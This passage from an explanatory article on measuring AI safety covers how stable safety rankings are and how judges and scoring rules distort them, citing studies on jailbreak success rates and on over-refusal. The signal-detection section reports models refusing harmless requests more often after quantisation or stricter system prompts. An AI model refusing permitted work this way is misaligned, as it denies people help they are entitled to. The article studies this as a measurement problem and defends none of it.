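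Sharing draws can also change the result of a pairwise comparison. In the yes-or-no example with separate draws, the safer model wins outright 24% of the time and the less safe one 14%. With shared draws, the figures are 10% and 0%, so the gap is still ten points. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that with more than two models, even the ranking can change, however many responses the evaluator collects. Shared draws measure the same average failure rates with fewer responses, but they change what win rates measure.

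*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores a model without sampling any responses. The method feeds the model harmless conversations and attempted attacks, and records its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) just before it would reply. It uses the harmless conversations to estimate the range of normal activations, then measures the angle at which each conversation's activations turn away from that range. The final score, Jensen-Shannon separability, measures how much the distributions of these angles differ between kinds of conversation. In a safer model, the distributions for attacks and harmless conversations should be further apart.

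The same text produces practically the same activations every time, so this score has no within-prompt variance, though it still depends on the choice of prompts. Lin and colleagues report that, across more than 40 models and 20 attack methods, it ranks models much as conventional attack testing does, using less than 1% of the tokens and running time. Both rankings could still change with new prompts, even though the two metrics agree. Evaluators also need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

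### Comparing two halves of the prompts

An evaluator who can't afford a second set of prompts can split the first one. The split-half test goes like this:

1. Divide the prompts at random into two equal halves.
2. Score every model on each half and rank the models twice.
3. Calculate Kendall's tau between the two rankings.
4. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

If the six models' failure rates of 4% to 24% are their true rates, splitting 200 prompts into halves of 100 gives an expected tau of about 0.75 between the halves. This understates the reliability of the full test, because a half-length test is noisier. Two separate sets of 200 prompts would have an expected tau of about 0.85.

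Adding a seventh model that fails 90% of the prompts inflates the result from 0.75 to 0.82, as it also inflates discriminative power. The evaluator can therefore compare two metrics only on the same models and splits.

A single average also doesn't show which pairs are unstable. Ellen Voorhees and Chris Buckley addressed this for search engines in 2002 by counting how often two systems swapped places from one set of queries to another, and relating that count to the gap between the systems. The next table gives the approximate chance that each pair of the six models would rank in opposite orders on two separate sets of 200 prompts.

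| True failure rates | Chance of opposite orders |
|---|---|
| 4% and 5% | 35% |
| 5% and 8% | 16% |
| 8% and 12% | 14% |
| 12% and 18% | 7% |
| 18% and 24% | 11% |
| Any pair at least 7 points apart | under 1% |

The gap between the models with failure rates of 5% and 8% was not significant on 200 prompts, but a second set of prompts would reverse their order only about one time in six. A developer who must choose between them can reasonably pick the one with fewer failures, though the difference remains unproven.

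A six-point gap is less reliable between 18% and 24% than between 12% and 18%, because scores vary more as the failure rate approaches 50%. Gaps on different metrics aren't comparable, since five points on a failure rate and five points on a graded harm score may mean different things. To compare metrics, an evaluator can count how many pairs of models swap order when prompts or responses are drawn again. Ties need to be counted separately, because a metric that gives every model the same score produces no swaps.

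### Redrawing with the bootstrap

In a bootstrap, the evaluator draws 200 prompts with replacement from the original 200 instead of cutting the test in half. Each drawn prompt comes with every model's responses. The evaluator then rescores the models and notes their order. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the share of redraws in which one model beats another and the range of ranks each model occupies. If the prompts come in families, the evaluator has to draw whole families.

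With only five prompts, the chance that the ranking of models A and B holds when prompts are redrawn can be calculated exactly. B had the lower unsafe rate on the mean of all four responses. It stays ahead if at least two of the five draws are prompts that A fails, which happens in 66% of redraws. A comes out ahead in the other 34%.

The bootstrap can also make the result of a small test look too stable. Under the worst-of-four rule, A ranks ahead of B in 99% of redraws, because B failed all five prompts and no redraw can include a prompt that B would pass.

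Keeping each prompt's responses together can change the verdict. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 2,617 questions, both directly and inside three scaffolds (programs that run a model through several steps before it gives a final answer). One scaffold, ReAct, lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. A bootstrap that redrew whole questions gave a 95% interval from −1.2 to −0.2 points. A calculation that treated the direct and ReAct answers as unrelated gave −1.7 to +0.2. The first method therefore shows a small loss of safety, but the second shows no clear effect.

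### Changing the benchmark

Gringras took 2,617 questions from four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The six models were February 2026 versions from six companies. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded responses came from an older Gemini model that had answered the sycophancy questions by mistake.

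In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five of the models 70 multiple-choice questions on sycophancy and 60 from BBQ, a test of social bias. Each model answered every question in two set-ups. The table shows each model's share of safe answers, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Sycophancy | Bias (BBQ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% (1) | 90.0% (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% (2) | 95.8% (2) |
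| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% (3) | 96.7% (1) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% (4) | 95.0% (3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% (5) | 94.2% (4) |

Five of the ten model pairs swap places, so tau is zero. But each BBQ score is based on only 120 answers, and the top four models are within three answers of each other, so new questions could easily reorder them. GPT-5.2 drops from first place to last, which accounts for four of the five swaps, but it gave only five fewer safe answers on BBQ than Llama 4.

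The larger experiment is better evidence that the benchmark matters. Gringras divided the variance in the verdicts among its possible sources. The benchmark accounted for 15.1%, the model for 1.5%, and the scaffold for 0.5%. The benchmark's share mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others, which lowers every model's score without changing the order. The order can change when some models do relatively better on some benchmarks. This interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 1.9%, slightly more than the differences between the models themselves. However, an interaction can also occur without a change in order if the gaps between models are larger on some benchmarks than on others. With direct questions, the best and worst models were 38 points apart on sycophancy and 6.6 points apart on bias.

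An online dashboard for *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) includes the claim that rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". It uses all 62,808 responses, including those that Gringras later excluded, and attributes 8.1% of the variance to the model. The evidence supports only the weaker claim in the paper's October 2026 version, that rankings depend on the benchmark.

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, combines these sources of variance into one figure for how well a model's average score would carry over to other conditions. With n_b benchmarks and n_s scaffolds, the coefficient is

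G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mb / n_b + σ²_ms / n_s + σ²_r / (n_b × n_s))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models that persists across benchmarks and scaffolds, σ²_mb and σ²_ms are the variances of the model-benchmark and model-scaffold interactions, and σ²_r is the residual variance. A value of 1 means that the differences between the models would persist on other benchmarks and scaffolds, and 0 means that none of them would.

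For the five models with complete data, Gringras estimated G at 0.251. The estimate of σ²_m was 0.00069, so the models' underlying scores typically differed from the average by about 2.6 percentage points. By the formula, the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds added a typical error of about 4.5 points. Gringras calculated that using twelve benchmarks instead of four, and eight scaffolds instead of four, would raise G to 0.51.

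These estimates are very rough, because the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises G to 0.58, and putting the excluded responses back lowers it to 0. Five models and four benchmarks are too few to tell whether the combined ranking is worthless or quite dependable. This uncertainty supports Gringras's advice not to base a release decision on one combined score, but it doesn't prove that combined scores are unreliable in general.

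Two benchmarks can also disagree without either being wrong, because a model can be less biased than its rivals but more sycophantic. Adding prompts is the usual remedy when two samples from the same source disagree, but when a bias test and a sycophancy test disagree, it may only confirm that the models have different faults.

### Changing the weights

An overall score that combines several tests depends on how much each test counts. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored 121 models on 46 tests in nine areas, including privacy, over-refusal and resistance to attacks. Its main ranking gives the nine areas equal weight, and the paper also ranked the models under 10,000 random sets of weights. Tau between these rankings and the equal-weight ranking was 0.775, so about 11% of model pairs swapped places. Strong and weak models stayed in broadly the same groups, but the order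 within a group often changed.

They also chose six sets of weights to suit particular uses, such as healthcare and writing code. Among the top 15 models, the average tau between two of the resulting rankings was only 0.455, meaning that 27% of model pairs swapped order. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved 13 places between its best ranking and its worst. It scored 91.1 out of 100 for privacy and 51.4 for resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 48.4 and 99.5. With equal weights, the two models are only 1.7 points apart, so a modest change in the weights can put either one ahead.

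All of these rankings use the same responses. Apart from one test, Deniz and colleagues sampled a single response per prompt at temperature 0. Their results therefore show how much the ranking depends on what the user cares about, but not how much it would change with new prompts or responses. Only 8.4 points separate the top 20 models, so new prompts could well reorder some of them even with the weights fixed.

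### Metrics that hardly move

A small standard error doesn't always mean a precise comparison. Suppose a developer replaces the failure rate with a "safety index" equal to 90 plus a tenth of the percentage of safe responses. The six models with failure rates from 4% to 24% would then score between 97.6 and 99.6. Their standard errors and the gaps between them would both be a tenth of what they were, so the index would look steady from one set of prompts to the next but separate the models no better than the failure rate did.

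An average can also stay almost the same while the responses behind it change. As a control, Gringras tested the six models on 500 factual questions. A scaffold that splits each question into parts changed the verdict on 30.9% of the answers, but the average moved by only 0.8 points because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

A metric is harder to interpret when it is stable because every model gets nearly the same score. When Gringras gave five models the BBQ questions without answer options, they all scored between 97.5% and 100%. New questions of the same kind would probably produce similar scores, but they wouldn't show whether the models are all nearly free of the bias or the questions are too easy to bring it out. Testing a model known to be more biased could settle this, because its score should drop if the questions can detect the bias.

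## Does the metric respond when a model becomes safer or less safe?

To test a metric's sensitivity to change, an evaluator makes a model's responses worse by a known amount and scores them again. The score should move in the right direction, roughly in proportion to the change, and by more than its noise. The easiest way to run the test is to edit saved responses without changing the model.

Suppose a safe model fails 2% of prompts. The evaluator replaces a random 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of its responses with unsafe responses to the same prompts, then compares the result with an unedited set. A few of the replaced responses were unsafe already, so replacing 5% raises the true failure rate by 4.9 points, from 2% to 6.9%. With a separate set of 200 prompts for each score, the standard error of that difference is

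√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.069 × 0.931 / 200) ≈ 0.0205

and the expected shift is 0.049 / 0.0205, or 2.4 standard errors. The table repeats the calculation for two judges. One makes no mistakes. The other catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

| Responses replaced | Rate, perfect judge | Shift in standard errors | Rate, imperfect judge | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
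| 0% | 2.0% | 0 | 6.5% | 0 |
| 2% | 4.0% | 1.2 | 8.0% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6.9% | 2.4 | 10.2% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 11.8% | 3.9 | 13.9% | 2.4 |

Both rates rise in proportion to the share replaced, but the imperfect judge shrinks every shift by a quarter and its false alarms add noise. Detecting the 5% replacement equally well with the imperfect judge would take about three times as many prompts.

The 0% row is the control. Two unedited sets should differ only by chance, so if the difference between them is statistically significant in more than one comparison in twenty, the evaluator has underestimated the noise.

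Improvements to an already safe model are hard to detect because it rarely fails. This model fails about four of the 200 prompts, and even if a safeguard prevented all four failures, the p-value would be about 0.12.

The test should use fresh responses to measure noise, because a real change to a model rewrites many responses and some of their verdicts change by chance. Reusing the same responses and changing only the replaced ones would leave out this noise and could make the test look much more powerful. At 5%, only ten responses would be replaced, with nearly all going from safe to unsafe and none from unsafe to safe.

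### Does a more harmful response get a worse score?

Replacing responses is a fair test only if the judge recognises the harmful ones. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly. It pairs each of 238 harmful prompts with four harmful responses and eight harmless ones. Of the harmless responses, three are safe (a refusal, a warning and a redirection), three answer a different prompt, and two are useless (one repeats the prompt, and the other agrees to help but doesn't).

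A metric can earn credit on a prompt only if it scores all four harmful responses above all three safe ones. If it does, it gets a full point when the lowest-scored harmful response also scores above every irrelevant and useless one, half a point when it ties with the highest of them, and nothing otherwise. The overall score is the average over prompts. The table shows some of the results, along with separate scores for distinguishing harmful responses from refusals and from empty agreement.

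| Metric | Overall | Against refusals | Against empty agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.634 | 0.992 | 0.895 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.563 | 0.979 | 0.845 |
| Best GPT-4o judge | 0.523 | 0.996 | 0.570 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), a safety classifier | 0.456 | 0.920 | 0.489 |
| Keyword list | 0.008 | 0.492 | 0.412 |

METEOR and ROUGE-1 are old measures of word overlap, designed for translations and summaries. Here they compare each response with two known harmful answers to the same prompt. An empty agreement such as "Sure, here is a guide" shares few words with a real guide, so it gets a low score, while the model judges often rated it as harmful. In the comparison with refusals, the GPT-4o judge did slightly better than either measure. The surprising result therefore depends on how much empty agreement a comparison contains. A test in which models mostly refuse or comply might contain very little.

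No metric did well overall. METEOR scored highest of about 20, at 0.634, and Yang and colleagues conclude that existing metrics are still not reliable enough.

This benchmark compares responses only within a prompt, so doing well on it doesn't make a metric suitable for calculating a failure rate. Suppose a metric gives the harmful response 0.30 and the safe one 0.20 on one prompt, and 0.15 and 0.10 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, yet no single cut-off separates harmful from safe. If the evaluator averages the raw scores instead, a harmful response to the first prompt shifts the average twice as much as one to the second. Word-overlap measures also need harmful reference answers for every prompt.

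Adding more harmful text shouldn't make the verdict safer either. *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?* (Fandina, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by joining prompt-response pairs that a judge had already scored. It drew 1,000 random sets of four from 50 pairs that the judge had rated 4 or 5 on a five-point harm scale. GPT-3.5 rated 203 of the joined sets as safe, though it had flagged every pair in them separately. GPT-4o did so for only two.

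Both judges' ratings depended on the order of the pairs. GPT-4o judged sets of 16 pairs with mixed scores. It rated about 80% of the sets as safe when the safest pairs came first, about 40% when the same pairs were in random order, and 1% when the most harmful came first. Two reward models (models trained to predict which responses people prefer) were less affected by order, but on average they gave lower scores when the same text was repeated.

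These judges are old, and all the responses came from one small model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The tests are still useful because they need no new human labels. They matter most for evaluations that score whole conversations, where a judge reads many exchanges at once and could miss a failure that follows a long safe opening.

### Changing the model in measured steps

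Editing responses tests the metric under controlled conditions, but the inserted failures may be more obvious than a real model's. Quantisation can change the model itself by a measured amount. It stores the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) less precisely so that the model fits on a phone or laptop. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 possible values.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, scaled this rounding error up and down. On 400 prompts designed to get past refusals, the original Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of the requests and the 4-bit version 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points. With half the rounding error, the drop was 5.8 points. Across all the versions, including one with double the error and one with its sign reversed, the rate fell almost linearly, by about 7.2 points per unit of error. Random errors of the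 same size moved the rate up or down, with an average change close to zero.

This is good evidence that the fulfilment rate responds smoothly to a change in the model, but weaker evidence that the rate moves by the right amount, because nobody knows how much a given rounding error should change safety.

Kaya used 8-bit versions as a control because 8-bit rounding barely affects a model's general ability. In a separate test of 562 prompts on three models, the 8-bit versions changed 3% to 10% of the verdicts. These changes largely cancelled out, as they did in Gringras's test on factual questions, so the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points and every interval included zero. An evaluator who counted changed verdicts would have reported a large effect where there was probably none.

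By contrast, the 4-bit Llama fulfilled 41 fewer of the 400 requests than the original. The original alone fulfilled 54, and the 4-bit version alone fulfilled 13. The standard error of the difference is about eight requests, so the change is about five standard errors.

The size of a shift can be much less certain than its direction. Under a different type of attack, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B gave more harmful responses than the original, by 6.2 points when scored by the model judge and 19.4 when scored by hand. Many responses reached the length limit just as they began to comply. The judge tended to count these as safe, while the human annotator tended to count them as harmful. Kaya was the only annotator, and the 95% interval for the human estimate runs from 6.0 to 33.4 points, so the true shift could be close to the judge's figure or several times larger.

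### When the judge's errors change too

A change to a model can alter how it writes as well as how safe it is. If the judge makes more mistakes on the new style, the metric moves even when safety doesn't. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and a the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = s × p + a × (1 − p)

If s and a stay the same, the measured change is (s − a) times the true change. A judge that is better than chance can therefore shrink a change but can't reverse it.

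Suppose the imperfect judge from the first table starts to flag 8% of safe responses instead of 5%, because the new version of the model writes longer warnings that mention the harm. The true failure rate stays at 2%, but the measured rate rises from 6.5% to 9.4%. The measured rate would rise by the same amount if the evaluator replaced 4% of the responses with unsafe ones. Testing more prompts would not correct the error, and would make the false increase more statistically significant.

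*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) looked for this problem in eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. Each model received 520 harmful instructions before and after 4-bit quantisation. A keyword detector measured an average drop in refusals of 4.7 points. Calibration against human labels reduced the estimated drop to 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. About half of the gap between 4.7 and 2.6 seems to come from detector errors, and the rest from responses that were neither refusals nor harmful.

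That was the corrected detector; the original missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe and those that began after the first 200 characters. The human labels are also a weak standard, since they cover only 100 responses and the two annotators often disagreed before settling on a label. Still, Abbas and colleagues give a good reason to check the judge on responses from both versions of a model, not just on a general test set.

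Fine-tuning can cause larger errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five harmless data sets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts after each of five passes through the data. The rate of harmful responses generally rose over the first two passes and then fell. For both of the larger models, the rate ended close to where it had started, so a single test after the first pass would have suggested lasting damage where there was little.

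Two of the data sets trained the models to answer with a single letter or word, and the Qwen models began to answer safety prompts the same way. Llama Guard classified many of these one-character replies as unsafe, although they couldn't have helped anyone do harm. The metric showed a loss of safety when the models had lost the ability to answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a fine-tuned model's ability alongside its safety.

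The rate of harmful responses and the rate of compliance didn't match well even on models trained to follow general instructions, which were unlikely to give incoherent replies, so incoherence wasn't the only source of disagreement. The apparent effect of fine-tuning also depended on the safety benchmark.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A standard error based only on prompts and responses omits this variation. To claim that one training method is safer than another, an evaluator needs to repeat the training as well as the test.

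### Telling requests apart or refusing more of everything?

The 4-bit Llama model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, so it became safer as measured by attack success rate. Some of this apparent gain could come from refusing more requests in general. Kaya also tested harmless requests written in the same style as the attacks, and the original refused 9.5% of them, compared with about 15.2% for the 4-bit version.

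Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the theory's basic model as an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For refusals, the evidence is how harmful a request appears, and a language model refuses when that exceeds its threshold. The language model can improve by separating harmful from harmless requests more clearly, or it can just lower the threshold.

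Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for harmful and harmless requests, measured in standard deviations. A value of 0 means the model can't tell the two kinds of request apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A lower criterion means the model refuses more readily.

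Suppose a developer tries two safeguards on the same model, and the model gives an unsafe answer to every harmful request it doesn't refuse.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 20% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Safeguard X | 92% | 24% | 8% | 2.11 | −0.35 |
| Safeguard Y | 92% | 10% | 8% | 2.69 | −0.06 |

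For the original, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Both safeguards cut the attack success rate from 20% to 8%, but only Y makes the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. X lowers the threshold for refusing, and the developer could probably have got the same result by telling the model to be more cautious.

With 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests for each version, the attack success rate falls by about 3.5 standard errors under either safeguard. Under Y, d′ rises by about 2.4 standard errors, but it barely changes under X. The attack success rate is more sensitive, but it can't distinguish the safeguards. A developer deciding which safeguard to keep would also have to report d′, which takes more data to measure.

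*RefusalBench* uses Youden's J, which also penalises over-refusal but depends on the threshold. J is H minus F, or 0.70 for the original model. If the threshold dropped until the model refused 98% of harmful requests, the same d′ would imply that it refused about 47% of harmless ones, and J would fall to 0.51. J could be a reasonable measure of how useful the model is, but it doesn't measure how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

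The same formulas can be applied to Kaya's figures for Llama if every unfulfilled harmful request is counted as a refusal. The original model has a d′ of about 1.44 and the 4-bit version about 1.42, while the criterion falls from 0.59 to 0.32. The calculation is rough because the labels for harmful and harmless requests differ slightly, but it fits Kaya's conclusion that the 4-bit model had not become better at recognising harm.

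Safety training could have a similar effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes that when training data repeatedly pairs stock refusals with harmful prompts, the model learns to associate refusal with the prompts' surface wording. It would then also refuse harmless prompts that share that wording.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured response bias and discriminability in 13 models. They wrote eight types of system prompt, with priorities such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each type had three levels of clarity, from vague advice to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases. The requests were the same for every system prompt. The next table shows partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains once the effects of the other factors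 are removed.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Type of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

Every model had a lower criterion with prompts that emphasised refusal (0.30 on average) than with prompts that emphasised answering (0.55). Clearer prompts lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, but average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. A stricter system prompt can therefore lower a product's attack success rate without making the underlying model better at recognising harmful requests.

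The differences between models were much larger. Among the ten open models, which answered all 850 requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.08, GPT-6 Astra 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 2.88, but these three received only 28 to 30 requests each.

With only 28 requests shared by all 13 models (8 unsafe and 20 safe), a single mistake can change d′ a great deal. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, Gupta and Tanwisuth add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total. With this correction, a model that made no mistakes in one pass through the 28 requests would have a d′ of 3.57, and failing to refuse one unsafe request would reduce it to 2.95. That drop is more than twice the difference in d′ between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Repeating the requests under many system prompts makes each estimate steadier but adds no new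 requests. The scores are too uncertain to rank the three models.

The definition of a refusal also limits what d′ can show about safety. Gupta and Tanwisuth count clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals. A model that answers a harmful request with harmless advice is therefore scored as if it had complied, and can have a lower d′ than a model that refuses. An evaluator can avoid penalizing safe answers by counting any safe response to a harmful request as correct, and any unhelpful response to a harmless one as a false alarm.

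## How do failure rates, graded scores and repeated attempts compare?

Most safety benchmarks score a model with a binary rate, the share of its responses judged unsafe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on binary rates. The main alternatives are graded harm scores and rates based on several responses to each prompt.

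No published study appears to have run several safety metrics on the same outputs and reported discriminative power, stability and sensitivity to change for all of them. Comparing the metrics therefore relies on some calculation and on studies that cover one or two of these properties.

### Binary rates when failures are rare

A binary rate is easy to explain, and the judge makes only one decision per response. It works poorly when almost every response is safe. Among the six hypothetical models with failure rates from 4% to 24%, nine of the 15 pairs differed significantly on 200 prompts. If all six rates were ten times lower, from 0.4% to 2.4%, the models would average about one to five failures each. Even the safest and least safe models would be only 1.7 standard errors apart, so a typical test would separate none of the 15 pairs. About two pairs would tie exactly, and the safest model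 would pass all 200 prompts 45% of the time.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *S-EVAL* that fixed benchmarks gradually stop distinguishing new models, because the models learn to refuse prompts that used to cause failures. The researchers trained a model to write new, less obvious prompts. Harder prompts produce more failures, which makes differences between models easier to detect with a significance test, but the evaluator then has to rerun the older models because scores on the old and new prompts aren't comparable.

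The benchmark also has 10,000 basic prompts in each of two languages. That is close to the 11,300 prompts needed to distinguish a 0.5% failure rate from a 0.8% one, although prompts written by one model are probably not independent.

### What grades add

A graded score can separate models that have the same failure rate. Suppose a judge rates harm from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), and models P and Q each give ten unsafe responses to 200 prompts, a failure rate of 5%. If P's unsafe responses are vague and each get a 1, while Q's are detailed and each get a 4, the average grades across all prompts are 0.05 and 0.20, which are 2.4 standard errors apart. The average grade would also fall if a safeguard made unsafe responses vaguer without preventing any.

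Grading failures by severity can also make models harder to separate. Suppose two models fail on 5% and 12% of prompts, and each failure is equally likely to get a grade of 1, 2, 3 or 4. The failure rates are 2.5 standard errors apart, but the average grades are only 2.3 apart because random variation in severity adds noise. The graded score would need about a fifth more prompts to separate the models equally well. Grades separate models better only if the models also differ in how severe their failures are.

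An average grade also assumes that the steps between grades are equal. Suppose a safeguard cuts Q's unsafe responses from ten to two. P's grades now add up to 10 and Q's to 8, so Q looks safer. But if each grade is twice as harmful as the one below, the four grades are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the same responses total 10 for P and 16 for Q, which makes P the safer model.

Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and that 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. It is often unclear whether each step up in level represents a similar increase in harm.

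An evaluator can avoid the assumption by reporting the share of responses at or above each grade. If that share is lower for one model at every grade, that model has the lower average however the grades are spaced. P and Q don't meet that condition, since P has more responses at grade 1 or above and Q has more at grade 4. To rank them, someone has to decide how many vague answers are as bad as one detailed answer.

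### How well judges grade

Grading severity is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested three models as judges on a severity scale for agents. Each judge matched the reference grade on more than 85% of runs, with an average error of less than 0.4 of a level. But the judges tended to grade too high, and all three had trouble recognizing the most severe level. A comparison based on their grades could therefore miss the most serious failures, which are a major reason to grade severity.

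*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health conversations, provides weaker support for its grades. It used a model to rate severity from 1 to 5 and asked two experts whether each of 100 conversations was harmful. When ratings of 2 or more counted as harmful, the model and the experts agreed 78% to 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The experts also gave only yes-or-no answers, so the check can't show whether a conversation rated 4 was worse than one rated 3.

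Some judges hardly use the middle of their scale, so their scores carry little more information than a binary verdict. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. One judge scored responses from 0 to 10, but most of its scores were close to 0 or 10, so the failure rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off. With another judge, which scored from 1 to 5, the failure rate was 4.6% if a 3 counted as unsafe and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

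Across the eight judges, the failure rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that people had labelled unsafe. The high overall agreement therefore came mostly from obvious refusals. Even the human labels didn't separate the models. The failure rates were 4.2% and 5.0%, or about 22 and 26 failures on 520 prompts each, a gap of only 0.6 standard errors.

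### Does the choice of scoring rule reorder the models?

Nguyen and colleagues tested three small, older models on 50 harmful requests with eight attacks. The rates below are their published results averaged over the attacks.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| StrongREJECT score above 0.5 | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

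The models rank in the same order under every judge, but the gaps between them differ widely. Llama 2 and Qwen3 are 29 points apart under keyword matching and only three under the classifier. That three-point gap wouldn't be significant if all 400 verdicts per model were independent. StrongREJECT gives the widest gap between Qwen3 and Vicuna. No judge gives the widest gap for both pairs, so which judge separates models best depends on which models the evaluator wants to compare.

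The order of the attacks changed with the scoring method. One attack had the highest success rate under keyword matching, at 96.0%, and the lowest under StrongREJECT, at 2.7%. Many of the responses contained no refusal phrase but didn't answer the request either.

A stricter definition of success can also widen a gap. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude judged each other's responses, which gave attack success rates of 60.9% for GPT-4o and 40.0% for Claude. When people counted only responses with usable harmful content, the rates were 45.8% and 0.0%, so the gap more than doubled. The human-verified rates are the fairer comparison because GPT-4o often counted Claude's refusals as successes if they followed the requested format.

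### Combining several responses

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, define three metrics for K responses per prompt, with K usually set to 5:

- Safe@1 is the average share of responses that are safe. It estimates 100% minus the one-shot rate, but uses all K responses.
- ConsSafe@K is the share of prompts on which at least half of the K responses are safe.
- Safe@K is the share of prompts on which all K responses are safe, so it equals 100% minus the worst-of-K rate.

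A model that fails with probability p on every prompt has an expected Safe@K of (1 − p)^K under the worst-of-K formula. The table shows the expected values of all three metrics for such models.

| p | Safe@1 | ConsSafe@5 | Safe@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 59% |
| 30% | 70% | 84% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |

A model that fails one time in ten looks almost perfect on ConsSafe@5 but unreliable on Safe@5. As the failure rate p rises from 50% to 70%, ConsSafe@5 drops by 34 points, while Safe@5 hardly changes.

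### When more attempts reverse the order

Which model looks safer can also depend on the metric. Suppose model D has a 10% chance of failing on each prompt. Model E has a 60% chance of failing on each of a fifth of the prompts and never fails on the rest.

| Responses per prompt (K) | D, worst-of-K rate | E, worst-of-K rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
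| 50 | 99% | 20% |

D is slightly safer with one response, and E is safer with two or more. E's rate levels off at 20% because E never fails on the other prompts, however many attempts are made.

The worst-of-ten gap is much easier to detect than the one-shot gap. On 200 prompts it is about ten standard errors, while reliably detecting the two-point gap between the one-shot rates would take about 3,800 prompts. Even averaging unlimited responses to the same 200 prompts would leave that gap at 1.2 standard errors, because E's average depends on how many of its weak prompts happen to be in the test.

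That doesn't make worst-of-K the better metric in general. The next table compares a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt with one that fails 2% of the time, again on 200 prompts. The last two columns give the gap between them in standard errors.

| K | Worst-of-K, 1% model | Worst-of-K, 2% model | Gap, worst-of-K | Gap, average of all K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
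| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 98.2% | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 1.1 | 18.4 |

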